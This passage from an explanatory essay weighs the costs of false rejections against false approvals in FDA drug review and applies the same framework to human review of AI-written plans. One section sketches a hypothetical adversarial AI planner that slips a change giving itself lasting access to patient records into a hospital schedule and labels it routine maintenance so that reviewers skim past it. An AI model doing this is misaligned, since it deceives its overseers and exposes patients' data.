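# The hidden costs of rejecting good proposals: drug approval, other precautionary licensing, and AI-generated plans

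## What is a wrongful rejection, and why does its cost go unseen?

Under an approval regime, nobody may carry out a proposal until a reviewer has approved it. Governments run many such regimes. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and other bodies license nuclear reactors, genetically modified crops and research on human subjects. Reviewers have to judge a proposal on the evidence before its consequences are known, so they sometimes make mistakes. They may approve a proposal that is harmful or useless, which is a false approval, or reject one that would have done good, which is a false rejection.

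| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposal | Correct decision: the benefit arrives | False rejection (Type II error): the benefit never arrives |
| Bad proposal | False approval (Type I error): harm or waste follows | Correct decision: no harm, no waste |

Statisticians call the two errors "Type I" and "Type II". Many people also call a Type I error a "false positive", but what counts as a positive depends on what the test is meant to detect. A drug trial tests for benefit, so its false positive is a useless drug that seemed to work. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA's draft guidance to drug companies, uses the phrase in this sense. An AI monitor checks for misbehaviour, so its false positive is a harmless plan that it flagged. "False positive" therefore means a false approval in drug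 trials and a false rejection in AI monitoring. The terms "false approval" and "false rejection" keep the same meaning in both fields because they describe the decision itself.

If trials stay the same size, a stricter statistical standard lets fewer useless drugs pass but makes more working drugs fail. Suppose, for illustration, that companies bring 1,000 drugs to trial and 200 of them work. Under the customary standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. If the trials are large enough to give a working drug a 90% chance, 20 of the 800 useless drugs pass and 20 of the 200 working drugs fail. If the reviewer tightens the standard to 0.5% and the trials stay the same size, only 4 useless drugs pass, but about 51 working drugs fail. Larger trials would reduce both errors but take more money and time. If only 40 of the 1,000 drugs work, the 2.5% standard passes 24 useless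 drugs alongside 36 working ones, which is why the FDA warns that a single trial at that level may not be enough when a drug had little chance of working to begin with.

### Delay, and the proposals nobody makes

Much of the harm of rejection can occur even when reviewers eventually approve a proposal. If a drug that would prevent 1,000 deaths a year waits two years for approval, 2,000 people die whom it would have saved. Rejecting the drug outright would lead to the same number of deaths if a better drug were due to replace it at the end of those two years. In this sense, a delay is a partial rejection. *Deadly Overcaution*, an essay of about 1990 from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank hostile to much federal regulation, poses a question for the FDA's press office: if a newly approved drug will start saving lives tomorrow, how many people died yesterday waiting for it?

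It is a fair question, but the approval regime is responsible only for the gap between when patients got the drug and when they would have got it without the regime. Companies would test their drugs even if no law obliged them to, as CEI concedes, and testing produces knowledge that doctors need. Nobody can observe when patients would have got the drug without the regime, and estimates of the lives lost to delay differ largely because people make different assumptions about that date.

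Other losses occur before there is anything to reject. A company will not develop a drug if the cost of getting permission exceeds what it expects to earn. Patents make this worse because they usually start running before trials begin, so each year of testing leaves one less year of protected sales. According to a medicinal chemistry textbook quoted by Econlib (2016), an economics website, firms never develop some compounds because too little protected time would remain to recover the cost. This also encourages firms to develop drugs for late-stage disease, where trials produce results quickly, rather than drugs for early disease or prevention. The Econlib blogger also discusses a 2015 study of cancer trials in the *American Economic Review*, *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, and blames the FDA as well as the patent system. The blogger criticises the study's abstract for mentioning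 patents but not the FDA's part in the problem, but thinks the study itself is much better.

The size of this deterrent effect is hard to estimate. CEI reports that between 1975 and 1979 the rate at which new American drugs first entered human tests fell to half that of the previous decade, and that industry managers mostly blamed regulatory and political pressure. They may have been right, but they had an interest in blaming regulation, and a shortage of good ideas could also have caused the fall.

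Fear of rejection can delay a drug even when the FDA rejects nothing. Karim Mikhail, acting head of the FDA's centre for biological medicines, writes in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that companies routinely submit more data than the agency needs before a first human trial because they fear a "clinical hold", an order that blocks the trial. The FDA (2026) estimates that submitting only the manufacturing data required at this stage can save 6 to 12 months.

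### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The American drug approval system took its modern form after the thalidomide disaster, which the United States mostly avoided. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It was first sold in Germany in 1957 and later in dozens of countries. In 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States as Kevadon. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA as one of a handful of medical officers, was assigned the application. According to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, she refused to approve it because she found the evidence inadequate, despite constant pressure from the company. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to rare and severe birth defects, which turned out to affect thousands of babies.

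The company had already given the drug to 1,200 physicians in the United States, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) counts 17 American births of deformed infants tied to it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, at first mainly about prices and advertising. The scandal built support for the pending bill, which both houses of Congress passed unanimously and President Kennedy signed on October 10, 1962.

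Under the 1938 law, a company had to show that a drug was safe, and it could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The 1962 amendments barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it, and required them to prove that it worked through "adequate and well-controlled" studies. CEI finds the second requirement ironic, since thalidomide was dangerous rather than ineffective and the old safety rule had kept it off the market. That history is correct, but it does not show that the requirement was pointless. Congress also told the FDA to review the drugs it had approved for safety alone since 1938, and by 1984, with that review nearly complete, the FDA had found about one-third of them ineffective. These were false approvals too, and they had gone largely unnoticed for years because a patient who stays ill on a useless drug looks much like a patient whose illness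 is hard to treat.

### What a drug passes through today

A company develops a new drug in the laboratory and then tests it on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must file an application with the FDA, which can block the trial or stop it later. Human testing normally has three phases, which CEI describes as follows. In phase 1, researchers look for toxicity and side effects, usually in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. In phase 2, they recruit a few hundred subjects, give the drug to some of them, and compare those subjects with a control group to see whether it works. In phase 3, they study hundreds to thousands of subjects over several years to work out details such as the dose. The company then sends everything to the FDA in an application that could exceed 100,000 pages when CEI wrote. To approve the drug, the FDA must have good evidence that it works and judge that its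 benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA keeps monitoring safety while the drug is on sale, since some side effects appear only when many more people take it.

For decades the FDA normally expected two convincing trials as proof that a drug works, although, as Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* points out, Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus supporting evidence since 1997. In February 2026 the agency's leaders announced that this would become the default, and the June draft guidance adopts the change. *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the draft as largely writing down what was already FDA practice. In the same draft the FDA says that for some serious diseases it may accept more uncertainty, given "the risk of rejecting or delaying the marketing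 of an effective therapy". The agency therefore recognises the error its critics complain of, but they disagree with it about how much weight that error should get.

### The invisible graveyard

The economist Alex Tabarrok made the same complaint in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education. When the FDA approves a bad drug, he wrote, newspapers tell the stories of people who died. When it fails to approve a good one, people also die, "but the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard."

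The deaths caused by a wrongful rejection go unseen because nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved. Suppose a disease kills ten patients in every hundred, and an unapproved drug would cut the number to eight. Two of the ten who die would have lived with the drug, but no doctor, relative or journalist can ever identify them, and most of the families will not know that the drug exists. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a page on the critical website FDAReview.org, contrasts these deaths with the case of a child injured by an approved drug, whose parents can appear on television. AIDS patients in the 1980s were an exception. They were organised, knew which drugs were in trials, and demonstrated outside FDA headquarters in October 1988. The difference in publicity between the two kinds of harm also affects what reviewers have reason to fear,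 but it would take separate evidence to show whether it makes them too cautious.

A reviewer who approves a drug will usually get some further evidence about the decision, while a reviewer who rejects one will often get none. The FDAReview.org page makes the stronger claim that a bad drug on the market tends to be found out, because it produces injuries, complaints and lawsuits, whereas a good drug kept off the market produces no signal at all. That overstates the difference. Thalidomide was found out because the injuries were so distinctive. A drug that slightly raised the number of heart attacks would leave victims almost as anonymous as the people who die for lack of a rejected drug, and the ineffective drugs of 1938 to 1962 stayed on sale until Congress ordered a review. A rejection can also be followed by new evidence, because the company can run another trial and apply again, and if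 a second country approves the drug, its patients provide a comparison.

The idea is much older than drug regulation. In July 1850 the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, in *What is Seen and What is Not Seen*, told the story of a boy who breaks his father's window. Onlookers console the father by saying that at least the glazier gets work. Everyone can see the glazier earn six francs. But the father would otherwise have spent the money on shoes, and nobody notices that the shoemaker has lost a sale. A patient who would have lived if a good drug had been approved goes unnoticed in the same way.

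The parallel is imperfect because Bastiat could be certain of the missing six francs, which the father could spend only once. A drug review is meant to find out whether an untested drug would save anybody, so the benefits lost by rejecting it are always an estimate, and can be inflated as easily as ignored. Bastiat also accepted paying for an army if the country needed one for its security, but objected to people who counted the expense itself as a gain. Likewise, a strict approval regime may well be justified, provided that somebody counts the benefits lost because of it.

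### Two strengths of precaution

Those who defend strict review often appeal to the precautionary principle, the view that a possible serious harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved it. Versions of the principle differ greatly, and the usual example of a weak one is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. As Penn State's *The Precautionary and Risk Based Principles* quotes it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but the words "cost-effective" still allow a regulator to ask what the measure would sacrifice.

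The 1998 Wingspread statement, as reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, goes further. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, though it also calls for examining all the alternatives, including no action. In the strong version as Penn State describes it, the costs of prevention do not count at all, so a reviewer who followed that rule would have no way to account for a false rejection. The rule is also hard to apply to medicines, because withholding one can itself threaten serious and irreversible harm. American drug law falls between these positions. The company bears the burden of proof, as under Wingspread, but the FDA weighs benefits against risks before it decides.

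### When an AI system writes the proposal

The same four outcomes arise when an AI system writes plans and human reviewers must approve each one before anyone carries it out. A hospital might ask for a plan to shorten its waiting list for surgery. If the reviewers reject a good plan, patients wait longer than they would have, and the hospital doesn't find out how much longer because the plan was never carried out.

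A fallible planner makes mistakes but does not aim to get bad plans approved. It might misread the hospital's inventory and book two operations at the same hour on the only heart-lung machine. An adversarial planner shapes its plans so that harmful ones pass review. It might write a schedule that shortens the waiting list but also includes a software change that gives it lasting access to patient records. It might label that change as routine maintenance because it expects the reviewers to skim those lines.

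With a fallible planner, the arithmetic of the 1,000 drugs applies fairly directly, because some share of the plans is bad and the review catches some share of those. An adversarial planner looks for the bad plans most likely to pass, so the chance that a bad plan passes is no longer fixed at 2.5% or any other number. Drug review falls somewhere between the two. The molecule doesn't change in response to the trial, but the company that sells it can choose which trials to run and how to present them.

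## How much harm has slow drug approval done?

Anyone estimating the losses from slow drug approval has to choose a proxy for how the market would have looked under looser rules. The economist Sam Peltzman made the first serious attempt in 1973, using the American drug market before the 1962 law as his proxy for the market without it.

### New drugs before and after 1962

*Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (FDAReview.org, 2020) describes Peltzman's method. He used figures for 1948 to 1962 to build a statistical model of how many new chemical compounds reached the American market as drugs each year. The most important of its three inputs was the size of the prescription drug market two years earlier, because a large market encourages companies to invest in research and a new drug took about two years to develop at the time. The model fitted the years before 1962 well, so Peltzman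 used it to predict how many new drugs would appear after 1962. The prediction was about 41 a year, but the actual average was 16.

Congress meant the law to keep useless drugs out, so a fall in the number of drugs isn't automatically a loss. Peltzman looked for signs that the law had done this, and *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) summarises his findings. If companies had been fooling patients before 1962, sales of a typical new drug should have dropped as doctors learned that it didn't work, and should have held up better once the FDA was checking. They held up no better. Peltzman also used the American Medical Association's judgments of which drugs were ineffective. These drugs were more common before 1963 but made up a slightly larger share of sales afterwards. He concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

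The main objection to Peltzman is that he blamed the law for the whole decline. Gieringer (1985), himself a critic of the FDA, raises this objection in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*. The decline began some months before the law took effect, and other countries had a similar one. Companies may also have become more careful on their own because thalidomide had frightened the public.

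Peltzman partly answered this by comparing the United States with Britain. American introductions fell 54% relative to British ones, and a cause that affected both countries equally, such as a shortage of good ideas, would not explain that difference. If his figures cover the same years, they imply that British introductions fell by only about an eighth. Other governments were tightening their rules at the time, so regulation may explain some of the British fall too. Gieringer also cites a study by Steven Wiggins, who used only data from the 1970s and found that regulation had cut the rate of new drugs by 60%. A worldwide decline probably explains some, but not most, of what Peltzman measured.

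Peltzman's treatment of useless drugs is weaker. He measured the value of drugs by what people paid for them, and Gieringer points out that worthless and even harmful patent medicines were often extremely lucrative. If a third of the 41 drugs a year in Peltzman's forecast were ineffective, as was the case for the drugs of 1938 to 1962 that the FDA later reviewed, only about 27 would have worked, and the fall to 16 would be about 40% instead of 60%. This correction is rough, because the FDA's review covered products of every kind and some of the 16 may have been useless too. The remaining loss is still substantial, though Peltzman measured it in money, not lives.

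### The drug lag

Britain offered a more direct comparison because it had comparable medical standards and a less demanding regulator. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, and his colleague Louis Lasagna found 98 drugs that went on sale in only one of the two countries between 1962 and 1971, 77 of them in Britain. Among drugs sold in both countries, the United States was first by an average of six months between 1962 and 1965, before the new law had its full effect. From 1966 to 1971, Britain was first by 15 months. CEI, which collects these figures, also cites a later study covering 1977 to 1987. Of the 204 new drugs that reached the American market in that period, 114 were already on sale in Britain, where they had been available for more than five years on average. Of the 186 new drugs that reached the British market, only 41 had gone on sale in the United States first.

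These counts show that there was a lag, but not how much harm it did. A delay harms patients only if the late drug is better than what they already have. Companies also decide where to apply first, so the regulator isn't responsible for all of the delay. Wardell and Lasagna did consider the drugs' value, and judged that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution.

FDAReview.org argues that the delay did not make drugs safer. It cites a 1995 comparison in which about 3% of approved drugs in the United States, 3% in Spain and 4% in Britain were withdrawn for safety reasons. But Britain and Spain approved more drugs, so similar percentages mean a larger number of dangerous drugs. Also, if a drug's dangers emerged during years of use in Britain before American approval, and the company then dropped its American application, the delay would have protected Americans, but the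 drug would not appear in the American withdrawal figures.

The lag has since reversed. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that 70% of new medicines were first approved outside the United States in 1992, while about 70% are now first approved in the United States. It also reports that the FDA's average review took more than 29 months in 1992, and that the median is now 12 months for a standard application and 8 for a priority one. The Chamber credits the user fees that drug companies have paid the agency since 1992.

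So for most new drugs, patients in Europe and Japan now wait for an approval that Americans already have. The Chamber groups all foreign countries together and does not report how long the wait is in either place. Even after approval, a European patient may have to wait again while a national health system decides whether to pay for the drug.

The FDA also approves drugs on less evidence than it used to. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed every novel drug the agency approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, since 2017, approvals have most often been supported by a single study. Estimates from the 1970s and 1980s therefore describe a slower and stricter agency than today's.

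### Where "10,000 lives a year" came from

The most famous deaths in this debate involve beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. The FDA approved the first one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain, and then held back newer ones for years. FDA commissioner Donald Kennedy defended the delay in a medical journal in 1978. He explained that the agency had required long animal studies before patients took the drugs because some beta-blockers were suspected of causing tumours.

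Wardell replied in the same journal that year. CEI quotes him as saying that one beta-blocker, practolol, "could now be saving 10,000 lives each year in the US". FDAReview.org still repeats the figure and names the drug, but doesn't mention that practolol damaged patients' eyes, skin and abdominal lining. Its British maker had taken the tablets off general sale before Wardell wrote. Gieringer lists about 1,000 British casualties between 1969 and 1975.

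Wardell knew about the injuries, but argued that doctors could by then keep them trivial compared with the lives saved. The American population was about four times the British, so similar use might have injured some 4,000 Americans over several years, while by his estimate the drug would have saved 10,000 lives a year. On those numbers, his argument was reasonable. But the side effects had taken years to come to light. If the FDA had approved practolol as early as Britain did, Americans would have taken it before anyone could warn them about the side effects.

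The FDA's own estimate for another beta-blocker, timolol, is a better basis for a number of this size. In November 1981 the agency approved timolol for preventing second heart attacks, and it estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. The estimate drew on a trial published seven months earlier.

The claim of 100,000 deaths appears in a *Wall Street Journal* editorial of 2 November 1981, headlined "100,000 Killed". Arthur Hayes, then the FDA's commissioner, answered it in a letter to the editor. The newspaper may have reached its total by multiplying 10,000 lives a year by ten years, which is CEI's figure for the length of the beta-blocker delay.

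Gieringer's own estimates of the deaths caused by the FDA's delay differ more than tenfold, depending on when the evidence is judged to have become good enough. If the delay is counted from the publication of the timolol trial, it lasted seven months, and 4,000 to 5,800 people died who could have lived. Wardell, however, held that there had been good clinical evidence for beta-blockers since 1974. Counted from then, the delay was seven years and the toll was 45,000 to 70,000.

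Both ranges also assume that every suitable patient would have taken the drug. Propranolol was on the American market throughout the delay, and doctors could legally prescribe it after a heart attack. Gieringer mentions this in a footnote but replies that doctors are reluctant to use a drug for an unapproved purpose. They may have been reluctant partly because there was no proof that it worked for that purpose, and earlier approval would not have supplied that proof. The delay very probably caused thousands of deaths, but whether it caused tens of thousands depends on how strong the evidence was in 1974.

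### Adding up all the drugs

Gieringer also tried to estimate the harm done by delaying drugs in general. He listed diseases that drugs had helped control, such as high blood pressure, stroke and pneumonia, and asked medical experts how much of the fall in deaths between 1950 and 1977 was due to new drugs. Their answers added up to between 50 and 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people.

That improvement took 27 years, so drugs were lowering the death rate by roughly 2 to 4 per 100,000 each year. If every drug had arrived a year later, each year's death rate would have been higher by that amount. In a country of about 200 million people, that means between 37,000 and 76,000 more deaths a decade. FDA approval of important drugs took 8 to 19 months at the time. Gieringer scaled his figures to those times, left tuberculosis out of the low estimates, and arrived at 21,000 to 120,000 lives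 lost a decade.

He admits that the method may overstate the loss, because it assumes that a delay in approval postpones every later benefit equally. Doctors had drugs for high blood pressure for over a decade before a public education campaign persuaded many patients to take them, so earlier approval might have changed little. He also counts the whole review as lost time, as if the FDA learned nothing from it. Drugs from before 1962, when approval was quick, saved most of the lives in his data, so he is assuming that later drugs would be as valuable. FDAReview.org cites him for a death toll "in the hundreds of thousands", which requires applying the upper part of his range to about two decades.

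Gieringer compared these deaths with the casualties that American strictness had prevented, which he put at 5,000 a decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. He based those numbers on disasters abroad, including thalidomide and an overly concentrated asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children. He estimated the deaths from delay statistically, but his list of disasters covers only incidents with at least 100 reported casualties, so it omits harm from bad drugs that went unnoticed.

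CEI prefers to estimate the deaths caused by one review at a time. In 1988 the FDA approved misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers caused by aspirin and similar painkillers, after a review of nine and a half months. The agency estimated that such ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year, and the drug reportedly prevented 94% of them. CEI concludes that the review led to 8,000 to 15,000 deaths. For streptokinase, which dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks, CEI starts from 700,000 hospital patients a year, of whom 9% died. The drug cut those deaths by 18%, or about 11,000 a year, so CEI attributes 22,000 deaths to the two-year review.

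These calculations avoid guesswork about foreign countries, but they assume that a drug reaches everyone who could benefit. CEI concedes that this is unrealistic. It replies that a review delays the drug's whole spread, so without the review misoprostol would have reached any given level of use nine and a half months sooner. That justifies counting the full length of the delay, but not assuming that every patient would eventually take the drug. For misoprostol, CEI also assumes that preventing 94% of ulcers would prevent 94% of the deaths.

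### Six months without a COVID-19 vaccine

Mulligan applied similar reasoning to the pandemic, where the death toll was unusually well documented. He asked what a six-month delay to a COVID-19 vaccine would cost the United States, and his simpler method takes one line:

0.5 years × 500,000 deaths a year × $2.1 million per death × 0.9 effectiveness ≈ $0.47 trillion

That is equivalent to 225,000 lives at $2.1 million each. The $2.1 million is a "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. Mulligan started with the usual American figure, which is $9.8 million after his adjustments, and scaled it down because the people who died of COVID-19 had on average about 4.1 years of healthy life left, compared with 19.1 for the general population. At the full $9.8 million, the same delay would cost about $2.2 trillion.

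This method leaves out what people give up to avoid infection, and Mulligan's second method includes it. Let E be people's exposure to the virus and t the health cost of each unit of exposure. Exposure also brings benefits, U(E), because people meet the virus while working, shopping and going to school. The net benefit is U(E) − tE. When a vaccine lowers t, the net benefit changes by

d[U(E) − tE] = [U′(E) − t]dE − E dt

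The last term, which is what the one-line sum measures, is the gain from lower risk if nobody changes their behaviour. The bracketed term is the gain from people going out more. It would be zero if they had already balanced risk and benefit ideally, because the benefit of a little extra exposure would then equal the harm.

To measure the whole change, Mulligan starts from an earlier estimate that shutting down all non-essential activity costs $4.3 trillion every six months and cuts private production by 25.4%. Suppose a vaccine would raise production by 5%. Having it six months sooner then saves 5/25.4 of $4.3 trillion, or $0.85 trillion. If the vaccine also halved the 250,000 deaths, that would add $0.26 trillion, for a total of $1.11 trillion. His other assumptions give totals between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion. The totals vary mostly because he tries production gains of 3%, 5% and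 10%, without estimating which is right. They exceed the one-line sum, which Mulligan says could be because he set one of his numbers wrongly or because people avoided exposure more than the risk justified.

Mulligan gives a price for delay that readers can rescale, without claiming that the FDA delayed vaccines by exactly six months. By the simpler method, a single month costs about $80 billion. It is harder to say how much sooner a vaccine could have come. The FDA authorised the first two in December 2020. Six months earlier, volunteers had been receiving Moderna's vaccine for only three months, and nobody knew that it would prevent 90% of deaths. Supply was also limited. By the end of December, manufacturers had distributed only about 14 million doses in the United States. Mulligan reasons that a delay in approval pushes back every later stage by the same amount, but this holds only if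 factories could have started that much earlier too.

Mulligan also argues that people waiting for an approved product turn to substitutes that nobody has to test. During the pandemic, a fifth of American adults skipped or postponed appointments for serious health problems to avoid infection. Schools closed, and pupils who stayed at home fell further behind in mathematics. Mulligan doubts that the closures prevented much infection. Shops could sell thermometers to screen for COVID-19 while regulators had yet to authorize better tests.

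The general point is sound, and a reviewer who compares a new drug only with the best existing treatment will miss it. The school example is less convincing as a criticism of the FDA. Most states closed their schools on 16 March 2020, the day the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine, so faster approval could at most have shortened the closures, not prevented them.

### The $10 trillion year

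In June 2026 the economist Tomas Philipson, a former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gave a much larger figure. In *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*, Philipson (2026) wrote that cutting one year from the FDA's "decade-long approval process" would create about $10 trillion in economic value. Unleash Prosperity, which Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* describes as a free-market policy group, published the underlying report, *The Multi-Trillion Dollar Opportunity in Reforming the FDA*. The group's page *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* (2026) credits the report to its "advocacy affiliate" and lists Philipson as a senior fellow.

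Philipson's article starts from the roughly $676 billion that Americans spent on drugs, biologics and medical devices in 2024. He takes consumers' gains from medical products to be about 15 times the price, so the value of one year's use of every medical product on the market comes to $10.1 trillion (15 × $676 billion).

However, a faster process can't bring forward products that patients already have. It could produce a gain of that size only as new products replaced the present ones, which would take decades, and economists normally give distant benefits less weight. Sources also differ on the range. Philipson gives $10 trillion to $49 trillion for speeding up development by one to six years, while Hogberg (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Best Healthcare Idea Isn't the One Getting Attention*, reports the same paper's range as $4 trillion to $61 trillion.

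Saving the year by speeding up the FDA's own review would mean abolishing the review, which now takes a median of 12 months for a standard application. Trials take up nearly all of the decade Philipson describes, and he proposes shortening the ones that test whether a product works.

### Drugs that would have failed their trials

Philipson's calculation starts from the sales of products that reached the market. A drug that failed its last trial has no sales, so the calculation leaves out the money patients would have wasted on it and the harm it would have done. The work by Gieringer and CEI has a milder version of this problem. They estimate how many people would have lived if drugs that turned out to work had come sooner, but nobody knew at that earlier date which drugs would work.

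Suppose five new drugs for one disease are each a year from the end of their trials, and only one works. The usual calculation assumes that faster approval would give every patient an extra year of that drug. But if doctors can't yet tell the five apart, only about a fifth of patients will get it, so the gain falls to about a fifth. Side effects from the other four drugs reduce it further, and some patients will give up an older treatment that was helping them. If four of the five worked, most of the gain would remain. Early release can also spoil the trials, because patients who can buy a drug have less reason to join a study where they might get a placebo.

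Whether this undermines Philipson's number depends on how the FDA saves the year. He wants it to extend "concurrent reviews" beyond cancer products, which need not weaken the evidence. He also favours externally controlled trials, in which researchers compare treated patients with people outside the study instead of a randomly chosen control group. Such trials can be quicker, but the two groups may differ in ways that make a useless drug look effective. Wider "right to try" rules, which let seriously ill patients take unapproved drugs, would put more people on drugs that later fail.

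His model is Operation Warp Speed, the $20 billion federal programme for COVID-19 vaccines. It saved time partly by paying companies to manufacture doses while the trials were still running. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have lost money on unused doses, but patients would not have been harmed. This supports spending more to finish trials sooner, but it gives little support to approving drugs on weaker proof.

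The best evidence for trusting doctors comes from "off-label" prescribing, or using an approved drug for a purpose the FDA hasn't approved. This is legal and very common, and Philipson and FDAReview.org both ask why a drug's first use should need proof of effectiveness when its later uses don't. FDAReview.org cites a 1996 study by the economist J. Howard Beales, who found that new uses appeared in a standard medical reference work an average of 2.5 years before the FDA recognised them. But an off-label drug has already passed trials for another use, and doctors have experience of its side effects. A drug that has never passed an effectiveness trial is riskier. Off-label prescribing also doesn't prove that a drug works for the new use.

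The clot-dissolving drug TPA shows why the FDA sometimes asks for evidence beyond a drug's immediate effect. In 1987 the agency's advisers accepted that TPA dissolved clots, but they wanted to know whether patients who took it lived longer. CEI treats this as a scandal, since government researchers had already stopped a trial because TPA seemed so much better than streptokinase, an older and cheaper drug. CEI's notes also cite a later study in which streptokinase did about as well. Earlier approval would still have helped patients who would otherwise have received no clot-dissolving drug, but TPA's apparent superiority over streptokinase was a poor guide to whether patients would live longer.

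Generic drugs nearly avoid the problem, because they are copies of medicines that have already passed their trials. The FDA needs to check that the copy matches the original and that the factory is sound. Even so, Mulligan reports that the median wait for approval rose from 32 months in 2012 to 42 months in 2015, with thousands of applications pending. He cites FDA figures showing that when a drug had one approved generic, the generic sold for only 6% less than the brand-name version, but when it had two, they sold for 48% less. During the wait, patients and insurers paid far more than they needed to for drugs already known to work.

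## What happened when drug review was made faster?

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which set deadlines for the FDA's reviews but left the standard of proof unchanged. The Act offers the best test of faster approval because economists can estimate, for the same group of drugs, how much people gained by getting good drugs sooner and how much harm came from drugs that had to be withdrawn. The test is still rough, because the Act applied to the whole country at once and nobody can observe what the FDA would have done without it.

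### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Under PDUFA, a company pays the FDA a fee when it applies to sell a drug, plus annual fees for its factories and products. The fee for an application with clinical data rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $573,500 in 2004. In return, the FDA promised to complete 90% of reviews on time. The deadline was six months for "priority" applications, which cover novel drugs and unmet needs, and twelve months for standard ones, later cut to ten.

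The deadline only requires the FDA to give an answer, which need not be an approval. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, list the three answers it could give at the time: an approval, a refusal, or an "approvable" letter naming the problems that the company had to fix first. The FDA could therefore meet every deadline while a drug spent years going through several rounds of letters.

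The fees matter as much as the deadlines. They eventually paid for about half of the FDA's drug reviews, which let the agency hire more reviewers. Extra staff can shorten the time an application waits unread without reducing scrutiny. But deadlines can also make reviewers hurry, so the effect on safety was hard to predict.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, examined 662 new drugs and found that the median time from application to approval fell from 23.8 months in 1987–92 to 16.2 months in the first five years of PDUFA and 12.3 months in the next five. Some of this would have happened anyway, since approval times were already falling by about 2% a year. After allowing for the type of drug and several other differences, the researchers found that the decline sped up to 9 or 10% a year in PDUFA's first five years and about 5% a year in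 the next five.

### What the extra speed was worth

To put a value on the time saved, Philipson and colleagues estimated when the FDA would have approved each drug without PDUFA. They then compared the drug's value under the two approval dates. In simplified form, the value of a drug is

W = βᵃ(w₀ + βw₁ + β²w₂ + …)

Here a is the number of years until approval, and w₀, w₁ and so on are the drug's benefits to patients and its maker in each year on the market. The discount factor β gives less weight to later benefits. At a discount rate of 3%, β equals 1/1.03, so a one-year delay reduces the drug's value by about 3%.

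Using sales figures for 284 drugs, researchers found that the Prescription Drug User Fee Act had raised the present value of those sales by about 1.2%. At a 3% discount rate, that is equivalent to the Act bringing the average dollar of sales forward by about five months.

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), the published version of the work, estimates that the 1.2% gain was worth $14 billion to $31 billion, with $7 billion to $11 billion going to drug companies and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much of a patented drug's value its maker captures through the price.

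They then divided the money by $100,000, a common estimate of what a year of life is worth, and got 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. (The 2005 working paper had put the lower figure at 180,000.) Because this total was converted from money rather than measured from patients' survival, a popular baldness treatment would add to it, while a cheap drug that saved many lives might add little. Peltzman's study of the 1962 law had the same weakness.

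The estimate is cautious in another respect. The formula counts all of a delayed drug's benefits as arriving later, whereas Gieringer and CEI counted a year's delay as a year of benefits lost for good. Their approach fits a drug that a better one will replace on a fixed date, and the formula undervalues speed for such drugs.

To estimate the harm, Philipson and colleagues looked at nine drugs submitted under PDUFA that later came off the market for safety reasons. They searched the FDA's adverse event database for deaths linked to these drugs. Doctors, patients and companies send reports to this database when they suspect that a drug has hurt someone. The researchers found reports of 3,252 deaths, which they converted into about 56,000 lost life-years.

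They called this an "extreme upper bound" because they attributed all nine approvals to PDUFA and counted no benefits from the drugs. But it is an upper bound only on the share of the reported deaths that PDUFA could have caused. If most deaths were never reported to the database, the true loss could be much larger.

The comparison is also closer than it looks. The gain was converted from dollars into life-years, so a higher value per life-year makes it smaller. At $300,000 per life-year, the other value considered, $14 billion to $31 billion is equivalent to only 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the lower figure is slightly below the 56,000 lost.

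Withdrawal rates offer a check on safety that doesn't depend on counting deaths. About 2 to 3% of approved drugs were withdrawn, both before and after PDUFA, and a statistical test showed no significant difference in how soon they were withdrawn. This is mild evidence that faster review did little harm. But withdrawals are so rare that, as Philipson and colleagues acknowledge, the test would probably have missed a moderate increase. Withdrawal rates also count every drug equally, although one widely used drug can do more harm than several that few people take.

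### Vioxx

Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, was such a drug. Merck introduced it in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The adverse-event database held reports of 1,349 deaths.

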